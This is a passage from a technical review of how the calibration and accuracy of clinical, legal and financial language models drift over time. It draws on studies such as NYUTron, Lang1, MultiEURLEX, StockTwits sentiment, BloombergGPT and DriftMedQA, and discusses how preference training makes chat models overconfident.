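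Even without the rescaling, the curves would make errors near the team's decision threshold hard to see. The threshold is 0.07, on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. If patients with a score of 0.05 actually had a risk of 0.07, the curve would be off by only 2% of the plot's height, but the error would change decisions.

The trial figures allow a rough check of calibration at the threshold, though it rules out little beyond a gross failure. NYUTron left about 16,200 discharges unflagged, all with scores below 0.07, and 579 of them (3.6%) led to a readmission. That rate could come from a calibrated model, but also from a miscalibrated one that scored all these patients at 0.01 or all of them at 0.06.

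Jiang, Chen and colleagues assessed Lang1 using calibration curves and the expected calibration error. They conclude that the models are well calibrated, whether fine-tuned on one task or on all five together. They do not break the result down by year. Even if it holds for 2024, there is no earlier value to compare it with, so it can't show whether or how calibration changed.

One would also expect prevalence to cause the least trouble on the readmission task. The paper reports the share of each outcome in each period. These shares can be used to calculate k, the multiplier from the theory of prevalence shift, if each outcome is treated as a yes or no.

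| Outcome | Training | First later test | 2024 test | k, training to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted within 30 days | 10.85% | 11.15% | 11.29% | 1.05 |
| Died in hospital | 1.88% | 1.93% | 1.78% | 0.94 |
| Stayed two days or less | 41.7% | 41.9% | 45.6% | 1.17 |
| Insurance claim denied | 12.2% | 12.0% | 13.9% | 1.16 |
| Comorbidity score above 7 | 0.090% | 0.088% | 0.172% | 1.90 |

The first later test covers June to December 2021, except for insurance claims, where it covers March and April 2022.

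If only prevalence had changed, a prediction of 0.40 for a short stay should have become 0.44 by 2024. The largest change is in the Charlson comorbidity score, which summarizes a patient's chronic illnesses. The share of patients in the top category nearly doubled. The hospital computes this score from diagnosis codes, so either sicker patients or more thorough coding of the same patients would raise it. Either way, a model calibrated on the training years could give the top category about half the probability it should. The expected calibration error would barely increase, because fewer than 2 notes in 1,000 belong to that category.

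### A longer test on coded records

Guo and colleagues used the records of adults admitted to Stanford's hospitals between 2009 and August 2021. They represented each patient as a sequence of days, and each day as a set of codes for diagnoses, drugs, tests and procedures. They trained a network to predict the next day's codes from the days before. The method resembles language modelling but uses only these codes, not text.

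The researchers then froze the network, used it to turn each patient's history into 800 numbers, and fitted a logistic regression on those numbers for each outcome. The baseline was a logistic regression on simpler features, mainly which codes appeared in the record in the last day, week, month or earlier. They trained everything on data from 2009 to 2012 and tested it on held-out patients from three periods, 2009 to 2012, 2013 to 2016, and 2017 to 2021.

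This design avoids two of the problems at NYU. Each patient contributes one admission, and the pretraining data excludes the test patients, so the model can't benefit from having seen their records. The later test periods also extend up to nine years past the training data. However, the last period includes about a year and a half of the Covid-19 pandemic, so its results reflect both gradual and sudden change.

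In the abstract, the team reports that after five to nine years, AUROC had fallen by an average of 3 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7 for the baseline. The average covers only the tasks on which the team found clear degradation, which were long stays and admissions to intensive care. The result for readmission was in the opposite direction.

| Outcome | Later period | Loss, pretrained model | Loss, baseline |
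|---|---|---|---|
| Stay of seven days or more | Mean over later years | 1.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Admission to intensive care | 2017–2021 | 3.3 points | 8.0 points |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2017–2021 | 7.3 points | 4.4 points |

For calibration they used the absolute calibration error. This is the average distance between a patient's predicted risk and the risk implied by the jointly fitted intercept α and slope β:

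ACE = (1/N) · Σᵢ |pᵢ − σ(α + β · logit(pᵢ))|

Here σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The ACE for the thousand discharges in the earlier example is 0.036 after a year. This equals the ECE because there are only two different scores, so the regression fits both groups exactly.

The pretrained model's calibration was not consistently better or worse than the baseline's, and the team warns that it could be worse. The team also compared the pretrained model with networks of the same design that they trained directly on each outcome, without pretraining. The pretrained model did at least as well as these networks on every task and measure, except for calibration in 2017 to 2021 on long stays and deaths in hospital.

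For long stays, the pretrained model lost only 1.3 points of AUROC, far less than the baseline, but by the last period its probabilities were less well calibrated than those of a network without pretraining. One possible cause is prevalence shift, which makes the probabilities less accurate without affecting the ranking, and which better pretraining does not prevent. Guo and colleagues don't identify the cause in their data, and they say that whether the worse calibration matters depends on the specific use.

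### Pretraining, size and the rate of decay

A model can perform better than another in every year and still decline just as fast. If one model falls from 84% to 77% and another from 80% to 73%, the first is better throughout, but both lose 7 percentage points. Most of the evidence that pretraining on clinical text helps with later patients is about how well models perform, rather than how quickly their performance declines.

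Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared NYUTron with other language models after fine-tuning them all on the full set of hundreds of thousands of labelled notes. On the notes from late 2021, NYUTron scored 2.4 to 3.2 points higher than the models pretrained on non-clinical text. But it was about level with a model pretrained partly on notes from the University of Florida (79.87% against 80.14%). Pretraining on the hospital's own text did give an advantage when only 1,000 labelled notes were available for fine-tuning.

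All the models did worse on the later notes than on the random test set, and the language models' performance seemed to decline more than that of the comparison model, lace+xgb. That model uses four facts about each patient: the length of the stay, how urgent the admission was, a comorbidity score and the number of emergency visits in the past six months.

One plausible reason is that those four facts mean much the same from one year to the next, while a language model can use anything in the note, including stock phrases that go out of fashion. The language model might also have gained more from the easy random test set, since four numbers are not enough to recognise a patient. NYUTron still scored 5.4 points higher than lace+xgb on the later notes, so a hospital that only needed a ranking would have been better off with NYUTron.

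The Stanford result for readmission fits this pattern, as the pretrained model again lost more than the simpler one. For long stays and intensive care, the simpler model lost more. So pretraining on records doesn't slow decay in general, and it came with faster decay for readmission, the outcome both hospitals studied. This finding comes from two hospitals with quite different baselines and concerns only ranking.

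Jiang, Chen and colleagues claim that larger models trained on more recent clinical text are more robust over time. They compared models with 100 million and 1 billion parameters, using three sets of pretraining text: NYUTron's original collection of notes, a much bigger collection covering 2003 to 2023, and that bigger collection plus web text. Replacing the original notes with the bigger collection improved the larger model's readmission results but not the smaller model's. They saw similar patterns for length of stay and insurance claims.

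All of these readmission results are for 2024. They show that the larger models were better in that year, but not that those models had declined less since 2021, because a model that was 2 points better in 2024 may have been 2 points better all along. The results also do not isolate the effect of recent text. The bigger collection has 14.5 times as many words as the original and more types of note, so the improvement may come from the amount or variety of text rather than its date.

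Lang1's labelled notes end in May 2021, but its pretraining text runs to 2023, so it was trained on two and a half more years of notes without labels showing which patients returned. If that helps, a hospital could keep a model partly up to date without waiting for outcomes. The later notes would probably help with new vocabulary, such as new drug names. But a model generally could not learn from unlabelled notes that patients with the same notes had become more likely to return. Repeating the pretraining would also be slow, since the billion-parameter Lang1 took about 30 days on 64 high-end processors, at an estimated cost of $180,000.

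Guo and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining set size in a separate experiment from the one that produced the 3% and 7% figures. They pretrained models on records from 36,000 to 1.8 million patients, fitted the logistic regressions on 2009 to 2019 and tested on 2020 and 2021. Transformers, the design behind most language models, ranked later patients better when pretrained on more patients. But the team points out that the smallest pretraining set ended in 2012 and the largest in 2019, so the larger sets were also closer to the test years. Size again had mixed effects on calibration.

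To separate these influences, a team would have to pretrain models on equal amounts of text with different cutoff years, fine-tune them on the same labelled notes, and test each one on every later year. The team could repeat this with models of different sizes. Hospitals like NYU Langone, with twenty years of notes, have the data to do this.

### Calibration year by year

Pang, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) observe in *FoMoH* that most benchmarks for patient-record models report only the AUROC, which measures ranking. Their benchmark also measures calibration. It compares six models of about 120 million parameters on 14 tasks, including predicting readmission, death in hospital and the onset of various diseases, using the coded records of some 5 million patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York. This comparison can show which way of building a model gives better probabilities,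 but showing drift would require measuring the calibration of one fixed model in successive years.

The way the team prepared their data shows another difficulty with testing across years. The records go back to 1986, and US hospitals have since switched from ICD-9, an international system of diagnosis codes, to its successor, ICD-10. The team translated the old codes into new ones, using the most frequent match where there were several, and dropped codes that weren't in the official conversion table. They also converted laboratory results to common units. These steps make old and new records comparable, but they remove some of the changes that a model in use at the time would have encountered, so the test may understate how much the hospital's data changed.

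Differences in how hospitals record data can prevent a model from running. Pang and colleagues could not evaluate MOTOR, a model Stanford had trained on its own patients' records, directly on Columbia's records because the two institutions represented units of measurement differently. That failure was easy to notice, but if a hospital changes the unit of one common blood test and the model accepts the new numbers, it will keep producing probabilities, and the errors will become apparent only when those probabilities are compared with patient outcomes.

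Measuring calibration by year would take little extra work at NYU, because the hospital already has the scores and outcomes for three periods. The 2024 test set has 97,586 discharges, about 11,000 of them followed by a readmission. Under the approximation used earlier for a thousand discharges, the standard error of the fixed-slope intercept would be about 0.01, compared with 0.11 in that example. The standard error for the notes from late 2021 would be about 0.015. The hospital could therefore detect a change of about 5% in the odds between late 2021 and 2024.

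A calibration intercept and slope for each period would be enough to start with. NYUTron and Lang1 both have scores for the same periods, so a comparison could show whether the model that ranks better also stays calibrated for longer.

### Old models, harder patients and staff who act

A model may do worse on later patients because it is out of date or because those patients are harder for any model to predict. Comparing it with a new model trained on the latest records helps separate these causes. Suppose an old model's AUROC has fallen from 84% to 77%. If the new model reaches 83% on the same later patients, the old one is out of date. If the new model reaches only 78%, replacing the old one would raise AUROC by just one percentage point.

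Guo and colleagues trained and tested a fresh version of their baseline on each later year. The NYU comparisons over time include no freshly trained model, so part of the fall between 2021 and 2024 could come from differences in the patients.

Calibration is easier to interpret than AUROC because patients whose outcomes are harder to predict lower the best AUROC that any model can reach, but don't prevent calibration. If a model was calibrated in 2021 and is not in 2024, the relation between its scores and the outcomes must have changed, and correcting the probabilities can in principle restore calibration.

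The later test doesn't show why the results changed. One possible reason is a change in the mix of wards. On the notes from late 2021, NYUTron's AUROC was 90.12% in neurology and 67.95% in general internal medicine, and the wards also had different readmission rates. If internal medicine came to account for more of the discharges, the overall figures could get worse without any change within either ward. A hospital can check this by calculating the results separately for each ward. It is harder to tell whether patients with similar notes are sicker than before, whether doctors now write differently, or whether more patients go elsewhere when they fall ill again. These changes can all shift a calibration curve in the same way, so the scores and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

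A test on stored records also cannot include the model's own effect on patients' care. The live trial of NYUTron deliberately excluded this effect too, by keeping the scores from influencing treatment. Jiang, Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals could eventually schedule follow-up calls for low-risk patients and avoid discharging high-risk patients too early. The second measure would change the length of stay, and therefore the discharge notes used as the model's input. If it also prevented readmissions, the model would seem to overestimate risk, as in the earlier home-visit example.

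## Time-split experiments in finance and law

Models trained on legal and financial text also do worse on later documents, so the losses at NYU and Stanford are not unique to hospitals. The losses range from about 1 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. All the studies used public text except one on BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg trained partly on its private archive. The studies measured how well models choose or rank labels, not calibration, so they provide only indirect evidence of calibration drift.

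### Topics in EU and UK law

The EU's Publications Office tags EU laws with topics such as "fruit", taken from the 7,390 in a thesaurus called EuroVoc. In *MultiEURLEX*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and Androutsopoulos (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a small general-purpose language model, to assign these topics to the English text of 65,000 laws. They scored it by R-precision, averaged over all laws. For a law with five topics, R-precision is the share of the model's five highest-ranked topics that are correct. BERT scored 74.0% when the laws were split at random into training and test sets, but 48.4% when it was trained on laws from 1958 to 2010 and tested on laws from 2012 to 2016.

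Some of that gap may exist because the random split was too easy, as at NYU. EU institutions issue many nearly identical regulations, and a random split can put one in the training set and the next in the test set. A cleaner comparison uses two sets of laws that are both later than the training data. The model trained on laws up to 2010 scored 58.7% on laws from 2010 to 2012 and 48.4% on laws from 2012 to 2016. The team had used the first set to choose training settings, which could have inflated the 58.7%, but the corresponding two scores under the random split differed by only 0.7 points.

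*Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2022) repeated the comparison with broader topics and added UK laws and biomedical articles. The table gives R-precision from both studies.

| Text | Topics in the scheme | Random split | Later documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK law | 18 | 92.9% | 83.6% | 9.3 |
| UK law | 69 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 11.8 |
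| EU law | 21 | 89.5% | 84.2% | 5.3 |
| EU law | 127 | 79.8% | 70.5% | 9.3 |
| EU law | 7,390 | 74.0% | 48.4% | 25.6 |
| Biomedical articles | 16 | 88.8% | 87.6% | 1.2 |
| Biomedical articles | 116 | 72.3% | 70.4% | 1.9 |

Performance fell much less on the biomedical articles than on the laws, even though the biomedical test set began three years after its training data ended, compared with two years for EU law. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that the larger training set and the good supply of examples for most biomedical topics may explain the difference. Whatever the cause, the rate of decay on one kind of specialist text is a poor guide to the rate on another.

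The gaps are larger for finer topics, and so are the changes in how often each topic occurs. Chalkidis and colleagues measured these changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of frequencies are identical. The divergence between the training laws and the later test laws was 0.04 for the 21 broadest topics and 1.67 for the full set. A random split gave 0.00 and 0.20, so chance accounts for little of the change.

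The training laws use 4,220 of the 7,390 topics and the whole collection uses 4,591, so 371 topics occur only after 2010. Fine-tuning pushes the probability of a topic with no training examples towards zero, and the odds formula for prevalence shift can't correct this because it would divide by a training frequency of zero.

### Changes in wording

In *ChronosLex*, Santosh, Vuong and Grabmair (2024) examined whether the words within each topic also change. They used UK laws, EU laws and about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For the court cases, a model had to identify either the articles of the Convention that the applicant said the state had violated or those that the Court found it had violated. They split the training documents by date into an older and a newer half, then compared the vocabulary of each half with that of the test documents, label by label. The older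 half differed more in every task. For the 21 broad EU topics, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is also zero for identical distributions, was 0.379 for the older half and 0.288 for the newer.

The two-step method for correcting prevalence shift without outcomes assumes that documents with a given label read the same as before, but these figures suggest that legal documents don't. Santosh and colleagues also point out that word counts miss words that stay in use but change their meaning.

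They then trained one model on each half, which separates the age of the data from its amount. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of labels the model assigned correctly, FP the number it assigned wrongly, and FN the number it missed. Training on the newer half gave a higher F1, averaged over labels, in all six tasks. The smallest gain was 0.3 points, for broad UK topics, which is well within the variation between runs. The largest was 5.3 points, for the finer EU topics, where runs varied by about one point. Training on both halves worked better still, so the older documents remained useful.

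A single split can mislead, for instance if Brexit or the pandemic falls on one side of it. Santosh and colleagues therefore also trained on everything up to a given year, tested on the next period, then moved the boundary forward and repeated the test. For the finer EU topics, feeding a model its training data in date order raised F1 from 44.2% to 45.0% on the single split, but lowered it from 35.6% to 34.6% on average over the moving splits. Both differences are small, but the choice of split changed whether date order appeared to help.

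### From F1 to calibration

A model can lose calibration while its F1 stays the same. For example, a model might give 100 laws a 0.9 probability of having a topic and another 900 laws a probability of 0.1. At first, 90 laws in each group have the topic, so the model is calibrated. If it assigns the topic to laws with a probability above 0.5, its F1 is 180/280, or 64%. Some years later, 72 of the 100 and 52 of the 900 have the topic. F1 is 144/224, again 64%, but the model now overestimates the topic's probability in both groups.

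R-precision is somewhat more sensitive than AUROC to changes in prevalence, because it ranks different topics against each other within one law. Suppose a model gives a law a probability of 0.5 for fisheries and 0.4 for energy. If the odds for energy have since doubled and the odds for fisheries have halved, the correct probabilities are 0.33 for fisheries and 0.57 for energy, and the order reverses. Prevalence shift alone would therefore lower R-precision but leave the AUROC for each topic unchanged. Drift in the probabilities could explain part of the 26-point gap in EU law, but the score would also fall if the model read the text less accurately.

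Methods that improve F1 on later documents may also make calibration worse. Chalkidis and Søgaard tested several methods that show the model every topic about equally often during training. One raised the average F1 for the 69 UK topics from 36.6% to 59.8%. But if sampling increases a topic's share of the training examples from 1% to 10%, the odds formula implies the model will overestimate that topic's odds elevenfold on ordinary documents.

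In *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, Liu, Han and Huang (2025) test a method that sends each document to sub-networks that specialise in similar older documents. They tested it on EU law and on consumer reviews, where the task was to predict the star rating. On the latest German reviews, it raised F1 from 34.0% to 46.7% but AUROC only from 75.1% to 76.3%. Ranking barely changed, so it probably explains little of the improvement in picking the final label. That improvement could reflect better probabilities, or merely a different balance between common and rare ratings. A calibration curve for each rating would help to tell the two apart.

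### Financial posts a month later

On StockTwits, a social network for investors, people can mark their own posts as bullish or bearish. Guo, Hu and Yang (2023), in *Predict the Future from the Past?*, collected 418,893 marked posts from 2014 to 2016 and trained models to predict the mark from the text. They tested each month's model on held-back posts from the same month and on posts from the next. These are the results for BERT, with F1 averaged over the two labels and over 35 pairs of months:

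| Training | Same month | Next month | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model on all posts so far | 67.4% | 66.2% | 1.2 |
| New model on the latest month only | 72.5% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| Last month's model, updated on the latest month | 79.1% | 75.8% | 3.3 |

The model with the smallest drop performed worst in both months, so a small drop alone is not a reason to choose a model. FinBERT, which was pretrained on financial text, did no better than BERT. Under the third method, FinBERT fell from 76.7% to 73.3%. This agrees with the hospital finding that pretraining on specialist text does not generally slow decay.

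Most posts were bullish. When BERT was trained on only the latest month, F1 fell by 8.3 points for the rarer bearish posts and by 1.1 points for the bullish ones.

The likely cause is concept shift, a change over time in the link between words and labels. Posts that mentioned Tesla were more often bullish in months when its shares rose, with a rank correlation of 0.46, so a model trained on one of those months learns to treat the word "Tesla" as bullish. In a simple word-based model, many of the most influential words were company names or stock symbols rather than words like "bulls" or "dump". BERT's losses were also larger when the link between words and labels had changed more from one month to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.39.

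GPT-3.5 showed no drop, scoring 66.4% on posts from the same month and 67.5% on posts from the next. But it received only two example posts from the current month, which gave it little advantage on that month's posts. Guo, Hu and Yang add that its training data covered those years, so the later posts may not have been new to it.

They contrast their results with health care, where they say the Stanford study shows that language models hold up over time, including when predicting readmission. That overstates the difference, since the Stanford model lost 7.3 points of AUROC on readmission. The two studies also can't show in which field performance decays faster, because they used different measures and tested over different gaps, a month in one and years in the other.

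### BloombergGPT

*BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early language model built on a company's own archive. The model has 50 billion parameters, and about half of its training text came from Bloomberg's collection of financial documents from March 2007 to July 2022. The other half was general text. Most of that collection was web pages, but it also contained company filings, licensed news and private documents. Bloomberg released neither the collection nor the model, because outsiders might be able to extract the text from the model.

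The paper does not report calibration over time. The team had a date for every document but did not use the dates to compare periods. The one explicit test on later data measured how well the model predicted the text of documents written after the training set ended. The model did better than three public models, most clearly on company filings. One result for one later period can't show a trend, and predicting the wording of a filing is a different task from estimating the probability of an event.

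The paper uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean offsetting the model's tendency to favour one word whatever the question. When the model chose between answers such as "positive" and "negative", the team sometimes divided each answer's probability by its probability after the bare prompt "Answer:". The resulting numbers can exceed 1, and the team did not compare them with how often the answers were right.

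*FinGPT* (2023) presents an open alternative to BloombergGPT. It warns that BloombergGPT can quickly become outdated and puts its training cost at $2.67 million. The warning is plausible, but it is based on how fast markets move, and it comes from a competitor.

### Public text and private records

Other researchers can repeat these experiments because the text is public. Two teams trained different models to sort UK laws into broad topics, using the same split by date, and both got an F1 of about 80% when they pooled all labels. Nobody outside NYU can check NYU's figures this way. Public laws also keep their real dates. Chalkidis and Søgaard left MIMIC-III out of their time-split tests because its notes do not have real dates.

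The documents in these tests are public, which makes the tests easy to repeat but weakens the comparison with private records. A public language model may have been pretrained on the test documents, without their labels. For UK and EU law, Chalkidis and Søgaard, and Santosh and colleagues, used a version of BERT pretrained on legal text that may have included laws from the test years. This would help the model with new vocabulary and make the loss in performance look smaller. A public model can't have been pretrained on a hospital's future notes, so it would not have this advantage there.

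The text in these experiments also changes for different reasons than private records do. Laws go through formal drafting, and one office assigns the EU topics. StockTwits posts come from many thousands of people, so no single person's habits matter much. In a private corpus, one new template or computer system can change every record overnight. A law firm's contract files or a bank's loan notes would resemble hospital records more closely than anything in these experiments.

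### How soon the outcome arrives

Finance and law differ in how long an organisation must wait to check a prediction and in how the relationship between text and outcome can change.

| Outcome | Wait | Typical change in the link |
|---|---|---|
| Share price the next day | One day | Can reverse with the market |
| Readmission within 30 days | 30 days | New treatments, patients or templates |
| Loan default within a year | One year | Recessions and lending rules |
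| Court ruling | Until judgment, often years | New laws and landmark rulings |

In markets, the same news can be good in one month and bad in another. Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg give the example of a company cutting 10,000 jobs, which sounds bad but can raise its share price. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance of a rise after one kind of headline and 30% after another, and both are correct. If the market changes and the true probabilities swap, the calibration slope goes from 1 to −1. With equal numbers of each headline, the fixed-slope intercept stays at 0 because the average prediction is still correct. The AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.30, so a check of ranking would catch the problem, unlike in the earlier readmission example.

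Such a check is possible within weeks when outcomes arrive quickly. StockTwits supplied about 11,600 marked posts a month, enough to estimate the fixed-slope intercept with a standard error of roughly 0.03. The Court of Human Rights test set had about 1,000 cases from more than a year. For an article violated in 5% of them, the standard error would be about 0.15, so only a change of a third or more in the odds would be detectable. In markets, however, a correction fitted to last month's outcomes may already be wrong.

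When a new law takes effect on a known date, a model's users know when to start distrusting its old probabilities and can check cases before and after that date separately. But they have no outcomes under the new law until judges have applied it, whereas when topic labels change, staff can re-tag old documents and retrain at once. Legal change can also come without notice, as when a landmark ruling overturns a precedent in a day or the meaning of a right widens over decades. Santosh and colleagues note that tracing a change in the Court's case law would require nearly identical cases with different outcomes, which are hard to find.

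## Experiments on models that write answers

Many domain language models write text instead of giving a risk score. They summarise a hospital stay, extract a diagnosis from a note or answer a question about treatment. For these models, calibration means that confidence matches how often the answers are correct, so about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. A summary can be partly right, so researchers often attach a confidence to each sentence rather than to the whole summary.

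The correct answer to "Which drug should this patient get first?" can change when a guideline does, whereas the fact of whether a patient was readmitted within 30 days stays the same. A clinician can check a summary on the day the model writes it, so there is little label delay, but someone has to read the record.

### Where the confidence comes from

When the answer is one of a few fixed options, the model's token probabilities give a confidence directly, as in Lang1. Longer answers are harder. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.97 each gets only 0.54. A longer answer gets less, even if it is just as likely to be right. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, get around this by asking the model whether the answer it has just written is correct. They then use the probabilities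 of the next token:

confidence = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "somewhat high". The model generates this statement like any other text, so it may bear no relation to how often such answers are right unless developers have trained the model to make the two match.

The remaining common method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. This needs only the text, which is why Jiang, Chen and colleagues used it for GPT-4o. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are. (At a temperature of 0.5, an 11.3% chance of "yes" would become 1.6%.)

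Their ten samples per question can make even a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose GPT-4o's underlying probability of readmission were 11.3% for every patient, the actual rate in the 2024 notes. The model would be calibrated, but the sampled scores would look like this:

| "Yes" answers out of ten | Score | Share of patients | Actual readmission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% | 11.3% |
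| One | 0.1 | 38% | 11.3% |
| Two | 0.2 | 22% | 11.3% |
| Three or more | 0.3 or higher | 9% | 11.3% |

The ECE of these scores is 0.078, more than twice the 0.036 that a year of drift produced in the example of a thousand discharges. A score of zero also has log-odds of minus infinity, so fitting a calibration slope requires altering the scores first. At NYUTron's threshold of 0.07, one "yes" is enough to flag a patient, but a patient with an underlying probability of 10% would get no "yes" answers 35% of the time.

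Estimating a 5% probability with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 475 samples. The Lang1 team used only ten, and limited most tasks to 1,000 notes, because of the cost. They used the scores to calculate AUROCs, for which rough scores are less of a problem.

### How training changes confidence

Pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning both minimise cross-entropy, which favours calibrated probabilities. Developers of chat models usually add preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers with a high predicted reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

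Xie and colleagues explain why training for reward makes confidence too extreme. Suppose "no" is the right answer to 70% of questions of some kind, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If the model answers "no" with probability q, its expected reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at q = 0.7. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the quantity that RLHF maximises as

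E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward, π the model in training, π_ref the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. The solution multiplies the starting odds between two answers by exp(Δr / β), where Δr is the difference in their expected rewards. In the example, Δr is 0.4, so a calibrated starting probability of 0.70 becomes 0.78 if β is 1 and 0.99 if β is 0.1.

DPO has a similar effect. As Xie and colleagues point out, its loss depends only on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one. If the same answer is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens.

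Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the combined effect of the training that follows pretraining. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. These are the averages over the six models:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
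|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.220 |

The models became more accurate and much less calibrated. The damage varied widely, with the ECE rising from 0.057 to 0.109 for the larger Llama model and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smaller Gemma. Gemma was right 58% of the time, so 0.421 is about what it would get by giving nearly 100% to every answer it chose. (The paper describes the measure as covering all four options, which would give such a model only about 0.21, so the table seems to count chosen answers only.)

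This comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training, because instruction-tuned models usually go through both. Xie and colleagues tested them separately by taking Qwen3-4B, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning, and training it further in three ways on the same data. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy cut the average ECE over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. It also improved how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, raising the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable. The test questions came from the same seven tasks as the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last.

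Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares reward schemes on three small models. If the reward subtracts the squared gap between confidence and correctness (the Brier score), a model earns the highest expected reward when its confidence equals its chance of being right. Most benchmarks lack this incentive. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that they give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right still raises the expected score.

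Stated confidence had the worst calibration in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests. They asked each model for its confidence in each of four options in turn. In the chat format, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.29 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether an option was correct. A model that stated 86% for every option would have an ECE of about 0.61, because only one of the four is correct. They cite earlier work that found stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities, so the ranking may depend on the models and on whether the test includes wrong options.

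The models also gave an answer higher confidence when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for the probability of "true" and 27 for confidence stated in words. Moving the answer into the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence without retraining. However, a software change that rearranges the prompt could also shift a hospital's confidence scores.

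Overconfidence from preference training is present from the first day of use, so it isn't drift. But a vendor may replace a chat model with a version that had different preference training, and the confidence scores can then change immediately. Strictly, this is a new model, although hospital staff may notice only that answers marked "90% confident" are correct more or less often than before.

### Outdated answers with high confidence

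Suppose a model answers 1,000 treatment questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. New guidelines then make 100 of those 900 answers wrong, so accuracy falls to 80%. This is concept shift, as described earlier, and the model is miscalibrated because its knowledge is outdated. Its confidence stays at 90% because it reflects the training text, in which every source may have agreed on the old treatment. Repeated sampling wouldn't reveal the problem, since the model might give the old answer every time.

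Lowering every confidence to 80% would restore calibration on average, but the 100 outdated answers would still be wrong, each with 80% confidence. Outdated knowledge and miscalibration can also occur separately. A model with outdated knowledge is calibrated if it gives low enough confidence on topics where practice has changed, and a model with current knowledge can be overconfident.

Most tests of outdated knowledge measure only accuracy. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged 70.07% of claims from before 2024 but only 48.74% of claims from after 2025. The claims are general, not medical, and the newer ones may have been harder. Unless its confidence fell by a similar amount, GPT-4o would be more overconfident on the newer claims. Models can misstate when their training data end, and several seem to have more than one partial cutoff (*LLMLagBench*, 2025), so users can't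 easily tell which questions are too recent.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, built a medical test called DriftMedQA from 195 recommendations in HIV and diabetes guidelines current in February 2025. They wrote a conflicting "outdated" version of each recommendation. For example, they changed a diagnostic threshold for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, from 6.5% to 7.0%, or replaced "may consider" with "should recommend". A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, one neutral and ten with a complicating factor such as the patient's own diagnosis. Seven models had to endorse or reject the recommendation in each of the resulting 4,290 scenarios.

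GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations and about 60% of the outdated ones. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% of the current ones and 72% of the outdated ones. Each model's overall score is the average of the share of current recommendations it endorsed and the share of outdated ones it rejected, so a model that endorsed everything would score 0.50. GPT-4o scored 0.65, the best of the seven models, and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.60. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the outdated recommendations, but its overall score was no higher than 0.60. It therefore endorsed at most about 40% of the current ones, so much of its apparent skill at spotting outdated advice was a tendency to reject recommendations in general.

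The team also measured contradictions by taking the pairs in which a model endorsed at least one version and calculating how often it endorsed both. The lowest rate was 34%, for Ministral-8B, and larger models did not do consistently better.

The researchers tried two remedies. One was retrieval, which added the two most relevant current recommendations to the prompt. The other was DPO, with the current version as the preferred answer. Contradictions changed as follows for the two models that retrieval alone made worse:

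| Model | No remedy | Retrieval | Retrieval and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 70% | 26% |

DPO alone brought Llama-3-8B to only 43%. The combination worked best for all three models the team tried it on, but the conditions were favourable. The retrieval collection held only the 195 recommendations in the test, and the team continued DPO until the models had memorised the pairs. A hospital would have to find out which of thousands of recommendations had changed.

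Another weakness is that the team invented the "outdated" versions, so a model that accepts the 7.0% threshold may be agreeing with a plausible number instead of recalling an old guideline. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by using dated facts about who held a position and when, which lets it distinguish an answer that was once true from one that never was. DriftMedQA also records only "endorse" or "reject", so it can't measure calibration. If DPO, the remedy, made the answers more current but the model more confident in its remaining errors, DriftMedQA wouldn't detect the rise in confidence.

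### Setting an error limit instead

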